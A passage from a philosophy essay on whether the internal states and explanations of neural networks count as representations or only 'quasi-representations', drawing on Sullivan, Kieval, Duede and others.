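Kieval's *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* discusses an argument that Florian Boge made in 2022. People can reason from part of an ordinary scientific model to part of the world. Boge thinks that the inside of a network lacks the concepts this requires, and that some of its weights may have no meaning. He also argued in 2021 that, without a human interpreter, talk of representations inside a network is at best a metaphor. Quasi-representation is compatible with much of this because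 it doesn't require the network's internal states to be about anything.

In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023), Duede allows that a network as a whole may represent its target, but sees no general evidence that its units, layers or weights represent individual aspects of it. He compares networks to the Ising model in physics, a grid of tiny magnets that point up or down. The model can represent how a material becomes magnetic even if no single magnet in the grid stands for a particular atom. If large networks are like this, researchers who look for the meaning of each unit may find nothing stable. The no-miracles argument could still be sound, because its conclusion doesn't specify where in the network the quasi-representations are.

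In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan argues that networks can represent in the way that highly simplified toy models do. One of her examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which pieces on a checkerboard move if too few of their neighbours are like them. The board ends up segregated. No city works like this, since moving costs money and people care about more than their neighbours' race. But the model supports a more modest claim that is true: even weak preferences for similar neighbours make a city susceptible to segregation.

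Her account requires a way to translate facts about the model into claims about the world. She borrows an example from the philosopher James Nguyen, who compares a photograph of Barack Obama with a colour-inverted copy. The copy looks much less like him, but anyone who knows how to reverse the colours can learn the same things from it. Similarly, a network that works with resized images and lists of pixel values may represent a mole on somebody's skin.

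Sullivan expects the translation for a network to have two steps. A method such as SHAP identifies features that affect the network's decisions, and researchers then connect those features to the disease. She admits that the right translation for a particular network may be unknown. This is a serious gap, because nobody can draw the inferences without a translation, and scores from such methods may not be enough to establish how the network uses a feature.

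Kieval objects that scientists who use networks rarely make such translations. They run the network and read its prediction. If that is enough for representation, almost any device that gives correct answers represents its subject, and the notion becomes nearly empty. He proposes that a network can represent its target if its designers build relevant theory into the architecture. The design of AlphaFold 2, for example, favours distances between amino acids that obey the triangle inequality, so that the direct distance between two of them is never longer than a detour through a third. Kieval calls such choices "indirect characterization", because they connect the network to its target even if nobody can say what each unit means.

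In network A, for example, a designer who knows that the two doors matter equally could require each hidden unit to give both inputs the same weight. This rules out network B and guarantees that the hidden layer treats the doors alike. Kieval is right that such knowledge gives people a reason to trust the network beyond its test results, but there can be other reasons. Pizzochero and Ratti used a standard architecture for their classifier, and its success at a second hospital also suggests that it had captured something general.

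In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) is more willing to credit networks themselves with understanding. He says understanding requires an internal model that tracks real regularities, has stable links to the target and supports reliable predictions, and he thinks networks often meet these conditions. But he thinks they usually fall short of scientific understanding, partly because their internal symbols don't correspond to the parts of the target. This would explain why a network could predict the weather well but be of little use to a scientist who wants to reason about storms.

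### What could make an internal state about something

Whether "quasi" is the right word for representation inside a network depends on which theory of aboutness we accept. If aboutness always comes from human intentions, most hidden activations are about something only when somebody interprets them. If it comes from causes and functions, some activations may be about something even when nobody interprets them. For example, weather instruments connect GraphCast's inputs to the atmosphere, and training adjusted the network to forecast the weather, so a causal or functional theory could count some of its activations as being about the weather.

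Language models are a harder case because they are trained mostly on text. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that text carries information about the world because the people who write it live in the world. People also learn about quarks and ancient cities indirectly, from books and instruments, but language models depend entirely on indirect sources. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that developers further train chatbots to be factually accurate, which could give some internal states the function of matching the world. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, applies theories of scientific models and concludes that language models represent a class of appropriate texts, which their makers have constructed, and do not directly represent the world.

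These accounts could disagree about the Texas features in Anthropic's experiment with Dallas and Austin. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, the features may be about the state of Texas, while on Ruyant's, the model as a whole represents how people appropriately write about Texas. The experiment's results are compatible with both views. The term "quasi-representation" lets researchers describe what they found without choosing between them, as long as they specify which structure they mean and how the model uses it.

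### Whether an explanation is only a quasi-representation

For explainable AI, the 2024 argument implied that if successful networks contain accurate representations, a good explanation method for scientific use should uncover the ones the network uses. Shapley values fail this standard for network A because they are the same for network B. Under the 2026 argument, researchers could still locate $h_1$ and show that it equals the number of open doors. But if $h_1$ is only a quasi-representation, the network does not determine that the number is about doors, and whoever writes the explanation supplies that interpretation.

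An explanation can itself represent a network, which raises the question of whether it, too, does so only in a "quasi" sense. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel introduced the term for what is hidden inside networks, so applying it to explanations extends their definition. Two lines of reasoning might tempt someone to do so:

- Every usable explanation simplifies the network. What simplifies is not objective, and what is not objective can only quasi-represent.
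- Every explanation depends on choices by an observer. What depends on an observer is not really about the network, so it can only quasi-represent it.

We can grant the opening claim of each, at least for large networks. The problem lies in what follows.

A simplified description can still be objective. A hiking map leaves out nearly every tree, but whether the path crosses the river where the map shows a bridge doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Short descriptions of network A can be objective in the same way.

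An explanation may even have to leave things out to answer the question. *From Explanatory Success to Cautious Realism* makes this point about brains. To explain how an animal responds to its surroundings, neuroscientists have to relate brain states to things in those surroundings. A full account of each chain of causes would explain something else, so the simplicity of their explanation is a side-effect. Similarly, if someone asks how network A detects an open door, a list of voltages in the computer would be more detailed but would answer a different question.

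Some explanations also contain falsehoods, but that does not make them quasi-representations, which lack aboutness. An explanation can be wrong about something only if it is about that thing. A map with the bridge in the wrong place is still a map of that valley. Similarly, someone who presents the decision tree for OR as an account of A's hidden units misrepresents A. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) defends idealized surrogates, which can also be wrong about a network only because they are about it.

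Being observer-relative does not make a representation "quasi". On Giere's view, users' intentions are part of what makes a model represent its target. An engineer's note that "the second hidden unit takes away the excess" is about network A because she means A. If she had meant B, the same words would have been about B, and they would have been false. Whether the note is correct still depends on the network she means.

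A defender of the step could insist that only aboutness that needs no observer is real, but then photographs, equations and city maps would also be quasi-representations, and the label "quasi" would not distinguish explanations from them. Causal theories don't help the defender much either, since the engineer examined A before writing her note, and that examination connects her words to the network.

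The extended term fits some objects that nobody has yet offered as explanations. For example, an electrician might have drawn a decision tree for a different shop's alarm. The tree checks the front door first and, if that is closed, the back door. By coincidence, it gives the same outputs as network A for all four combinations of open and closed doors. The tree is therefore a quasi-representation of A's behaviour, related to it as the ant's trail is to Churchill's face. If the engineer finds the drawing and prints it unchanged in the manual for A, it becomes a representation of A. Readers can then fairly ask whether A also checks the front door first, which it doesn't.

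Even an accurate explanation of a network may not be about the world, so Sullivan's account needs a second step. If researchers find that a melanoma classifier relies on a certain kind of pigmentation, they still have to examine patients to learn whether that pigmentation indicates melanoma.
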